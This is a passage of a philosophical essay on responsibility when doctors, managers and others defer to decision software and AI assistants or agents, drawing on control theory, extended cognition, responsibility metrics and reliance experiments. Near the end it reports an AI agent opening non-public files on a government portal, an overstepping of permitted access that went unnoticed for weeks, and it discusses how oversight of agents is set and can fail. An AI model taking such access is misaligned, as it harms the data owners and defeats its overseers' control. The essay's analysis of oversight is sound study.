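The makers sell the same software to 200 hospitals, where a thousand doctors defer to it as Colin does. If the mechanism is drawn widely enough to include the software, one fault can make all thousand mechanisms unresponsive overnight. Tired doctors make mistakes too, but they are rarely all tired in the same way at the same time, so one can often catch another's mistake.

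If the hospital requires a second doctor's signature but that doctor also defers to the software, the signature adds nothing, just as comparing two airspeed dials doesn't reveal an error in the speed card used to mark both. Two programs that each fail independently on one day in a hundred will both fail on about one day in ten thousand, but two doctors who use the same program will both lose its help on one day in a hundred.

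Fischer and Ravizza's test applies to one person at a time, so the number of other people using the software doesn't affect Colin's control. But if each of the thousand doctors has lost control, there may be nobody at the bedside for their patients to blame. Porter distinguishes the people who deploy an autonomous system from those who design, constrain and approve it, and argues that its behaviour can respond to the deployers' reasons only as well as it responds to the designers'. The designers decided that the software would ignore free text, which limits what every doctor who defers to it can respond to.

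The makers may also have a much weaker claim to ignorance than the doctors. Colin sees only a few patients a day, so a week without flags could be luck. A company that monitored its software could see flags fall to zero at 200 hospitals within hours. If it didn't monitor this, we can ask why not. We can blame the company without counting its engineers as parts of anyone's mechanism. The wide mechanism includes the software they made, but the engineers have their own mechanisms.

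### The same verdicts without extended minds

Software that only advises Colin runs before he acts, so it is on the input side of Fischer and Ravizza's two-stage account. But the hospital could connect it to a pump. Colin would arm the pump each morning, and it would give every patient the drug unless the software raised a flag. The software would then be part of the outer process that leads from his hand to the patient.

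When the software fails silently, the patient in situation 5 again gets the drug. If Colin had left the pump unarmed, she wouldn't have got it, and he would have left it unarmed if he had read a notice about the fault. So he had control over the consequence, and his excuse is ignorance. The two-stage account gives the same verdict as the narrow mechanism here, although the software is now carrying out the treatment.

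Porter adapts the account by replacing the person's action with the machine's output. For the person to control the output, it must come from her practical reasoning and respond to reasons as she would. For her to control the harm as well, it must be reasonable to expect the harm to follow from the output, and the harm must occur mainly because of it.

In one of Porter's examples, a medical system increases a patient's medication based on her test results, one of which is wrong because of a sampling error. An experienced clinician would probably have ignored that result, but the system does not. The output comes from the clinician's reasoning, because she decided to use the system, but the system doesn't respond to reasons as she would. Porter adds that a machine always carries out the next step unless something interrupts it, which makes the problem worse because the system acts on the wrong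 result without pausing.

Under these requirements, Colin lacks control over the broken pump's output, because it no longer responds to reasons that he would recognise. The wide mechanism gives the same verdict, but this argument doesn't require the software to be part of his mind. The two versions differ on whether Colin's decision to arm the pump or the pump's output has to respond to reasons. Porter's version, like tracking, requires the output to respond.

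The two excuses also overlap. Porter's requirement about what it is reasonable to expect concerns knowledge, so a harm that nobody could have foreseen counts against both control and knowledge. Under Porter's solution, a harm remains attributable to the people who delegated the task to the system, even if they later lack control and knowledge, and they are to blame if the purpose didn't justify the risk. For Colin, that would make the decision to arm the pump more important than anything that happened inside it.

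### Measuring the human share

Engineers have tried to calculate how much of a decision comes from the person and how much from the machine. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. For someone choosing between two actions with the help of a program that sorts cases into two classes, the measure is:

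human share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the person's choice and Y is the program's classification. H(X) is an observer's uncertainty about the choice, in bits, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after the observer sees the classification. The share is 1 if the person's choices are independent of the classification and 0 if the classification completely determines them.

Colin's share is 0 when the software works, and Nadia's is 59 per cent if the ten situations are equally likely. She withholds the drug in nine of the ten, so H(X) is 0.469 bits. She always withholds it after a flag, which leaves no uncertainty. In the three situations without a flag she withholds it twice, which leaves 0.918 bits. Those situations are three-tenths of the cases, so H(X|Y) is 0.275 bits, or 59 per cent of H(X).

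When the software fails silently, her share rises to 100 per cent, although she now withholds the drug in only four situations. Colin's share is undefined (zero divided by zero), because he always gives the drug and there is no uncertainty to divide. A realistic calculation would include patients who should get the drug, but it still would not measure responsiveness to reasons.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the measure on 60 students who played quality inspectors in a factory. The students saw one rectangle at a time and decided whether it was defective or intact. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped, and they overlapped more for half of the students, which made the task harder. Each student worked with two programs, one that classified 69 per cent of items correctly and one that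 classified 87 per cent correctly. A red or green square showed the program's classification. The predictions assume that people make the best possible use of the program.

| Students' own task | Program's accuracy | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| Harder | 87% | 12% | 46% |
| Easier | 69% | 87% | 85% |
| Easier | 87% | 47% | 60% |

The gap was largest among students with the harder task and the better program. They overestimated their own ability, and their larger share made their decisions worse than if they had ignored the rectangles and followed the program.

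In a second experiment, 30 students did the harder task. With the same 87 per cent program, their measured share was 43 per cent, again far above the predicted 12. Another program was just as good at telling the items apart, but it was tuned so strongly to avoid missing defects that only about half of its red warnings were right. With that program, the predicted share was 73 per cent and the measured share was 85. So people's share depends on whether a program is tuned to give mistakes the same weight they do, as well as on how accurate it is.

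Most of the students were studying engineering, and they had a simple task with immediate feedback, so these percentages may not carry over to hospitals. The experiments add evidence that a human in the loop may contribute little. But they measure causal responsibility, and Porter argues that moral responsibility doesn't rise and fall with causal weight. Parents, for example, can be responsible for what follows from their young child's mischief. So a causal share of zero doesn't by itself excuse Colin.

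The measure also assumes a boundary between the person and the program, because it counts their contributions separately. If the software were part of Colin's mechanism, dividing the decision between him and the software would be like dividing it between his eyesight and his memory. A low human share is therefore not evidence against the wide mechanism.

An average share can't show what happened on one occasion, so *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) offers two further measures for single events. It begins with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to one trader's unauthorised deals in 2011. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own risk systems, and its chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign after ignoring such a warning.

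The first measure compares three estimates of the probability that something is wrong: one based on the program alone (S), one on the person's own observation (O), and one that combines both in the best way (B). If D is the distance between two estimates, then:

human share of the information = D(B, S) / (D(B, S) + D(B, O))

The second measures how reasonable the person's action was, given everything she knew. It is 1 if she chose the action with the highest expected value, and close to 0 if she chose one that was much worse.

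In the worked example, one case in five is a real problem. The program's warning alone would raise that probability to 72 per cent, and the person's own observations alone would lower it to 1 per cent. Together they put it at 8 per cent. The person contributes 79 per cent of the information and overrides the warning, which scores 1 for reasonableness. She made the right decision, but the outcome is bad because this case is a real problem.

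Reasonableness is closer to what we want to know when we blame someone, but it depends on what the person knew. Colin hadn't read the nurse's note in situation 2, so giving the drug could score 1, and the formula doesn't account for whether he should have read it. The formula also uses the person's own values for the outcomes, so a doctor who cared little about her patients could get a perfect score for a callous decision.

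### Moral reasons for drawing the boundary

Some philosophers think that evidence about how people use tools can't decide between extended and embedded cognition, and that moral reasons should. In *Overcoming Deadlock* (2019), Vold argues that both scientific and ethical reasons favour the extended view. Farina and Lavazza also prefer it, because they consider it more progressive and inclusive. In *Moral Reasons Not to Posit Extended Cognitive Systems*, Cassinadri (2022) criticises four of their arguments, which concern legitimate interventions, extended agency, better protection and better treatment. *Rejecting the extended cognition moral narrative* (2023) rejects two more arguments of this kind, including the argument that the extended view gives people with learning difficulties the cognitive credit they deserve.

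I think the critics are right about the mind. It may be kinder to believe that a device is part of someone's thinking, but that doesn't make it true. We can usually treat the person just as kindly without believing it. If a student with dyslexia uses a pen that reads words aloud, we can credit her with understanding the book even if the pen is only a tool.

Counting a tool as part of someone's mind can also work against the person it is meant to help. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, he has a stronger complaint against anyone who tampers with it, but a mistake in it is also more his own.

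There is a better case for using moral reasons to set the boundary of a mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza use the concept of a mechanism to work out who is responsible, and they ask readers to judge their theory by how well it handles hard cases. But this risks circularity, because Colin's lawyer would include the software in Colin's mechanism, the patient's lawyer would leave it out, and each could defend their boundary by citing the verdict it produces.

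People can avoid this by settling the reasons before they know whom the boundary will help. The hospital could announce that doctors will answer for whatever they do on the software's advice, because this encourages them to keep reading the notes. That is a good reason, and it would apply to Colin whether or not the software was part of his mind. But holding him to the rule would be unfair if the hospital gave him too little time with each patient to read the notes.

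## AI assistants and agents as parts of a person's mechanism

In 2019 José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold called AI systems that work as extensions of their users' minds "AI extenders". Clowes and colleagues quote a later version of the definition, which requires the AI to be directly responsible for the ability that the extender provides together with its user.

Suppose Otto replaces his notebook with an extender that has learned his habits. When he decides to see an exhibition, it shows him the museum's address before he asks, much as Inga's memory supplies the address without a search. Clowes and colleagues count this as a benefit because it saves him from looking things up. This makes the extender more like memory than the notebook was, but it also gives the extender some influence over what Otto thinks about, since it selects what to show him and when.

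Clark applied his view to generative AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He holds that people by nature build hybrid thinking systems, which combine the brain with other resources, and that we should think about working with AI in that light. He had earlier used a standard of automatic trust to exclude Google on a phone from the mind. By that standard, whether a chatbot can be part of someone's mind depends partly on how much users check its answers, which psychologists have begun to measure.

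### Help with forming an intention

Otto had already decided to go to the museum when he opened his notebook. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo consider help that comes earlier. In their example, someone describing the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing can't find the right word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and she accepts it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo expect AI to make such suggestions increasingly often. They call the resulting process "midtended" cognition because it falls between what a person intends from within and what extends into her tools.

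They compare generative AI to clay that begins to shape itself by anticipating the potter's hands. How well the AI anticipates a person depends on how much context it uses, from a few letters to everything the person has written. Midtended cognition also requires the person's and the AI's contributions to be closely interwoven. In an ordinary conversation people exchange complete remarks, while the processes inside a brain are too fine-grained to notice. A program that finishes a person's sentences as she types falls between the two.

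Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo treat the system's interventions as parts of the person's own intentional process. If they are right, the system can be part of the mechanism at the stage where reasons become an intention, which is earlier than the stage where an autopilot contributes.

Suppose Leila, who manages flats for a housing charity, is writing to a family that has waited two years for a home. She types "Unfortunately", and the program suggests "we have to close your application." She had meant to say that the wait would be longer, but the sentence looks sensible, so she accepts it. The decision to close the application came from the program, unlike the opinion that "abstruse" expressed, which the speaker at the conference already held.

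The decision to keep the program's sentence may still be hers, since she could have deleted it, and people don't choose which thoughts occur to them either. But if she would have accepted "we will write again in the spring" just as readily if the program had offered it, her reasons made no difference to which letter the family got. In that case she had the capacity to respond to reasons, but the program's first suggestion determined what the letter said.

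### Three uses of one assistant

Leila also uses the same AI service to store her notes on meetings with tenants and find them when she asks. When a flat becomes free, it tells her which of two families should get it and why. At night an agent works through the waiting list for six hours, emailing families, collecting their documents and removing families who no longer qualify. The table applies the tests for whether a tool is a person's own.

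| Test | Finding her notes | Giving reasons for a decision | Working overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant use and ready access | Yes | Only when a flat is free | It runs every night, but she can't consult it while she sleeps |
| Automatic trust | Usually | Perhaps, when she is busy | Yes, until she reads the results |
| Past endorsement | Of her notes, but not of summaries | No, the reasons are new to her | Of the task, but not of each step |
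| Integration | High | Moderate, and higher if it knows her past decisions | Low, since nothing passes between them for hours |
| Credit for her own ability | Some, if she knows what it tends to miss | Only if she can judge the reasons | Some, for setting the task well |
| Extended control | No, since it steers nothing | No | Yes, if it corrects itself and does what she reasonably expects |
| Taking responsibility | Easy | Possible | Possible, but she has less evidence to base it on |

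The agent, which resembles an autopilot, does badly on most of the tests for being part of her mind, but it is the only one of the three that could form an extended control system with her. The note-finder is more like Otto's notebook.

When Otto opens his notebook, he reads words he wrote, but even when the assistant only finds notes, Leila often reads a summary it has just composed. The summary might condense a two-page note into three lines and omit that a tenant is afraid of his brother. Leila never endorsed that summary, only the note. If past endorsement isn't necessary, as Clark came to think, the summary might count as what she believes, even though it leaves out part of her own note.

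It is also hard to say what she believed before she asked. Otto's address was in his notebook all along, but the assistant's sentence didn't exist until she typed her question, and a slightly different question might have produced a different answer. A defender of the extended view can reply that human memory also reconstructs the past each time we recall it, and we still say that people have beliefs while they sleep. That reply is reasonable if the assistant's answers are fairly stable, but if they change with the wording of the question, there may be no single belief to attribute to her.

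The provider can also change the assistant. Clowes and colleagues imagine an app that takes weeks to master. An upgrade then keeps all its functions but moves them around, so for a while its users can do less than before. Asking users for consent may not help much, because an app may stop working without an update, and some updates protect against attacks. In another of their cases, a company tests a memory app on people with Alzheimer's disease, who come to rely on it. The company then can no longer afford to maintain the app because it is developing a version for millions of others.

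An update to Leila's note-finder affects what she can find, but an update to the adviser might make it give waiting time more weight than a child's illness. The second change is more like a change to a person's values than to their memory. Leila wouldn't feel it happen. She would just read different recommendations, each with a plausible explanation.

Leila can't inspect how the adviser reaches its recommendations. This alone doesn't prevent ownership, but it limits what she can learn from the explanation. Suppose the explanation for giving one family the flat is that their son has asthma. She can judge whether that is a good reason, but she can't tell from the explanation whether the adviser would have chosen the other family if the boy had been healthy. She could find out by removing the asthma from the file and asking again. This is a small version of Fischer and Ravizza's test, and she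 can carry it out without understanding how the adviser works internally.

### Do people notice wrong answers?

The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition on which people rely on AI appropriately if they can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. This closely matches Fischer and Ravizza's distinction between recognising reasons and reacting to them. Under this definition, someone who accepts everything a very accurate system says isn't relying on it appropriately, even if she is nearly always right.

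*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a preprint, reports the largest of the recent experiments, three preregistered studies with 1,372 people in total. Participants tried to solve seven problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong one, with a confident explanation, to others.

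In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. Those working alone got 46 per cent of the problems right. Those with the chatbot got 71 per cent right when it was accurate and 32 per cent when it was wrong. The difference between the last two figures is large by the usual conventions (Cohen's *h* = 0.81). People with the chatbot were also about 12 percentage points more confident, although roughly half its answers were wrong.

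Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that someone adopts the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it. The table shows how often people who consulted the chatbot didn't follow its advice.

| Conditions | Didn't follow wrong advice | Didn't follow right advice |
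|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 20% | 7% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 25% | 20% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per problem | 28% | 33% |
| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 20% | 12% |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 42% | 8% |

The gap between the columns is a better measure of responsiveness than either column alone, since someone who rejected 42 per cent of all advice at random would not be responding to anything. In the third study, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned at once whether they had been right. Their gap was 34 percentage points, compared with about 8 for the others. Because they got the money and the feedback together, the study can't show which of the two helped.

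The figures for wrong advice probably overstate how many people gave up thinking. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people are already tempted to give to these problems, and people working alone were wrong 54 per cent of the time, so many of those who followed bad advice would presumably have made the same mistake without it. The fall in accuracy from 46 to 32 per cent is a safer measure of the harm, though it includes people who never opened the chatbot.

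Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn from experience. In four preregistered experiments, participants answered 30 questions with definite answers and then discussed five of them with an assistant. The first experiment included 123 students after exclusions. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time with some students, and for the wrong answer every time or half the time with others.

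When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful assistant persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 per cent for the helpful assistant and 48 per cent for the unhelpful one. People tended to rely heavily on the assistant at first and lose trust only when they saw evidence of mistakes. So they could reject a bad adviser, but they didn't recognise one from the conversations alone.

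More information from the system isn't always a substitute for feedback. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with AI advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the technical specifications. When the two conclusions agreed, people followed the advice more, although the researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement was no sign of accuracy. When the two disagreed, seeing the disagreement did not change what people did.

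Explanations made the participants' decisions more accurate by making them follow the advice more often, whether or not it was right. Following advice more often improves accuracy when the advice is right three times out of four.

Some research suggests that people don't always surrender their judgment. Shaw and Nave cite evidence that people often stop using an algorithm after they see it make a mistake. Mishra and colleagues mention a study in which inconsistencies within a single explanation made people rely less specifically on wrong answers. Jones and colleagues note that in some experiments with human advisers, people adjusted to the adviser's quality without feedback, for instance when the adviser's guesses were much worse than their own. People seem to manage best when they can see some sign of an error.

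Sometimes the right response to poor evidence is to give no answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this effect occurs even when the advice is wrong and accuracy is rewarded. In one of its studies, with 310 responses, people could decline to answer any of six questions, and some could also consult an AI. For Leila, saying "I don't know" would mean postponing the decision about the flat until she had visited both families. An adviser that always has a recommendation ready might make her less likely to wait.

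### Responsiveness without evidence of ownership

The researchers in these experiments varied the advice and observed what people did with it, which tests the narrow mechanism. Shaw and Nave's accuracy figures come closer to testing the wide mechanism. People and an accurate chatbot together found more right answers than people working alone, while people and a faulty chatbot found fewer. Relying on an assistant's responsiveness can therefore improve a person's performance while her own ability to catch its mistakes stays the same.

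"Surrender" also suggests a greater loss of control than the results support, at least by Fischer and Ravizza's one-case standard. Participants with a bonus and feedback rejected wrong advice about twice as often as the others, so presumably many who accepted it could have rejected it. They are more like the pilot who wants to get home than like Sam with Jack's device switched on. But none of the problems involved a moral reason, so the experiments can't show that people using an assistant still recognise moral reasons.

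The experiments show even less about ownership. Shaw and Nave suggest that people may come to believe the AI's reasoning is their own, but they measured confidence. Like Otto's trust in his notebook, confidence isn't a sign of ownership. To study ownership, researchers could ask people beforehand whether it would be fair to fine them for accepting the assistant's mistakes, then see whether those who say yes check its answers more.

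A single session is also too short to show how someone makes a mechanism her own. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that their studies capture only a snapshot, while people outside the laboratory use the same systems repeatedly. However, a participant who has used chatbots for years might already have taken responsibility for consulting them.

### A notebook or a colleague

If Leila asked an experienced colleague which family should get the flat, we wouldn't count him as part of her mechanism. He has his own mechanism, and she responds to what he tells her. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think that working with generative AI is closer to thinking with other people than to the standard examples of extended cognition, though not equivalent to it.

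Like a colleague, the adviser can raise a consideration that Leila forgot, object to her reasoning, and change its recommendation when she gives it a new fact. If it does this in an understandable pattern, and some of the considerations are moral, it seems to respond to reasons by itself. Including it in her mechanism would then be more like including the recorder in the conning officer's mechanism than like including a notebook in hers.

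But the adviser lacks other things that a colleague has. Baum, Kiener and colleagues point out in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that a manager can ask a subordinate whether he sees why something matters, and correct his understanding by talking to him. The subordinate has also picked up many of her expectations through training and working in the same organisation. They argue that nobody can count on any of this with an AI agent. A colleague can also apologise to the family that didn't get the flat, and others can hold him partly responsible for his advice.

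People seem less cautious with AI than with each other. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants trusted AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent. So Leila could treat an adviser that reasons like a colleague as if it were a notebook, which is probably the worst combination for noticing mistakes.

Whether the AI adviser is more like Otto's notebook or a colleague affects who can share the blame. If it is like the notebook, its bad recommendation may be a flaw in Leila's own mechanism. If it is like a colleague, it is outside her mechanism, but part of the reasoning came from something that nobody can hold to account. In either case, we can judge Leila by what we would expect of her with a human adviser. We would expect her to ask for his reasons and notice if he said nothing about the sick child.

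### An agent in a government portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. The company learned of this in August. Until then, nobody acting for the company could treat the incident as a reason to investigate the agent or warn the government.

The agent presumably opened the files in response to something, such as signs that they would be useful for its task. The files weren't public, which was a reason not to open them, but the agent opened them anyway. One failure doesn't show that a mechanism is unresponsive to such reasons. We would have to run the agent in similar situations, perhaps with clearer warnings, and see whether it ever held back for that reason. Even if it did, it would not have guidance control unless it had also taken responsibility for its mechanism, and on Battaglia's view only a person can do that.

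Suppose someone had set the agent's task and then turned to other work. If her mechanism included the agent, it was responding to whatever the agent responded to. But she contributed nothing at the moment the agent opened the files. Jack's idle device was not part of Sam's mechanism, and in this case the person was idle. It would be odd to say that she was responding to reasons just then because a program was doing so somewhere else.

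Fischer and Ravizza's two stages fit this case more naturally. The user's decision to start the agent came from her own mechanism, and the agent's work was the outer process. The agent wouldn't have opened the files if she had left it off, so the sequence was sensitive to what she did. But this condition is very easy to meet, since anyone who starts an agent could have left it off. It would give her control over the opening of the files even if no one could have predicted that the agent would open them.

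Responsibility therefore depends almost entirely on what people knew. The person who set the task might have known that the agent tended to go beyond its instructions, or she might have had good evidence that it didn't. The developers might have known more than she did. She and the developers could also have arranged to be alerted to such an event before August, and someone can be at fault for the lack of an alarm even if nobody was watching when the agent went wrong.

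### Setting the rules in advance

Someone who has to approve every step an agent takes loses most of the benefit of having one, but if she only looks for patterns afterwards, she may find a harm too late. Baum and colleagues describe an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the leader of a research group. It drafts routine replies, arranges meetings and declines minor requests, and some of her correspondence is confidential. They propose that she exercise *anticipatory oversight* by setting a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints and values before the agent starts, including the conditions under which it must stop and pass a matter to her. Afterwards she reads the agent's records and its justifications for what it did, and revises the agenda.

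The engineer Thomas Sheridan described the human supervisor of automation as someone who plans the task, teaches the machine the plan, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result. With an agent, monitoring and intervening are the hardest of these to do well, so the supervisor has to do more of her work before and after the run.

The agenda is meant to convey what Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call distal reasons, the general plans and values behind particular actions. Leila's agent might follow its instructions by removing each family that misses the deadline for sending its documents. But her charity exists partly for people who have no computer or can't read English well, and they are the most likely to miss the deadline, so the list would slowly lose the families it was for. A person who had worked at the charity for a month would probably see this without being told,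 but Leila has to write it down for the agent.

Baum and colleagues also account for her responsibility with what they call *strict moral answerability*. The person who set the agenda owes others an explanation of what the agent did, even if she wasn't at fault, because she had an opportunity to take precautions. Unlike ownership, this doesn't depend on her attitude, so Leila would have to answer to a family even if she thought their demand unfair. She can be answerable without being blameworthy, since her explanation might show that she did everything she reasonably could.

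None of this requires the agent to be part of anyone's mind. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, which helps to sort out what may have gone wrong in a case like the Australian one. The failure was one of specification if nobody had told the agent to stay out of non-public files, of translation if the instruction reached the system in a form that didn't cover this portal, and of compliance if the agent had a suitable rule and broke it. In each case, the delay until August looks like a further failure, of inspection, and other people may have been responsible for that.

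Anticipatory oversight can fail when it relies on the agent to recognise when to stop. A rule that an agent must stop and ask before opening a non-public file works only if the agent can recognise such a file. The human can respond to the reason only after the machine has detected it, as with the pilot whose displays can't show a truck. Inspection can reveal what the agent missed, but only after the first family has lost its place on the list. Some precautions avoid this problem. If Leila's agent has no permission to delete anyone, and can only list names for her to read in the morning, it doesn't need to recognise which removals would be wrong. Leila still does, and with sixty names on the list and a recommendation next to each, she may find it easy to approve them all.
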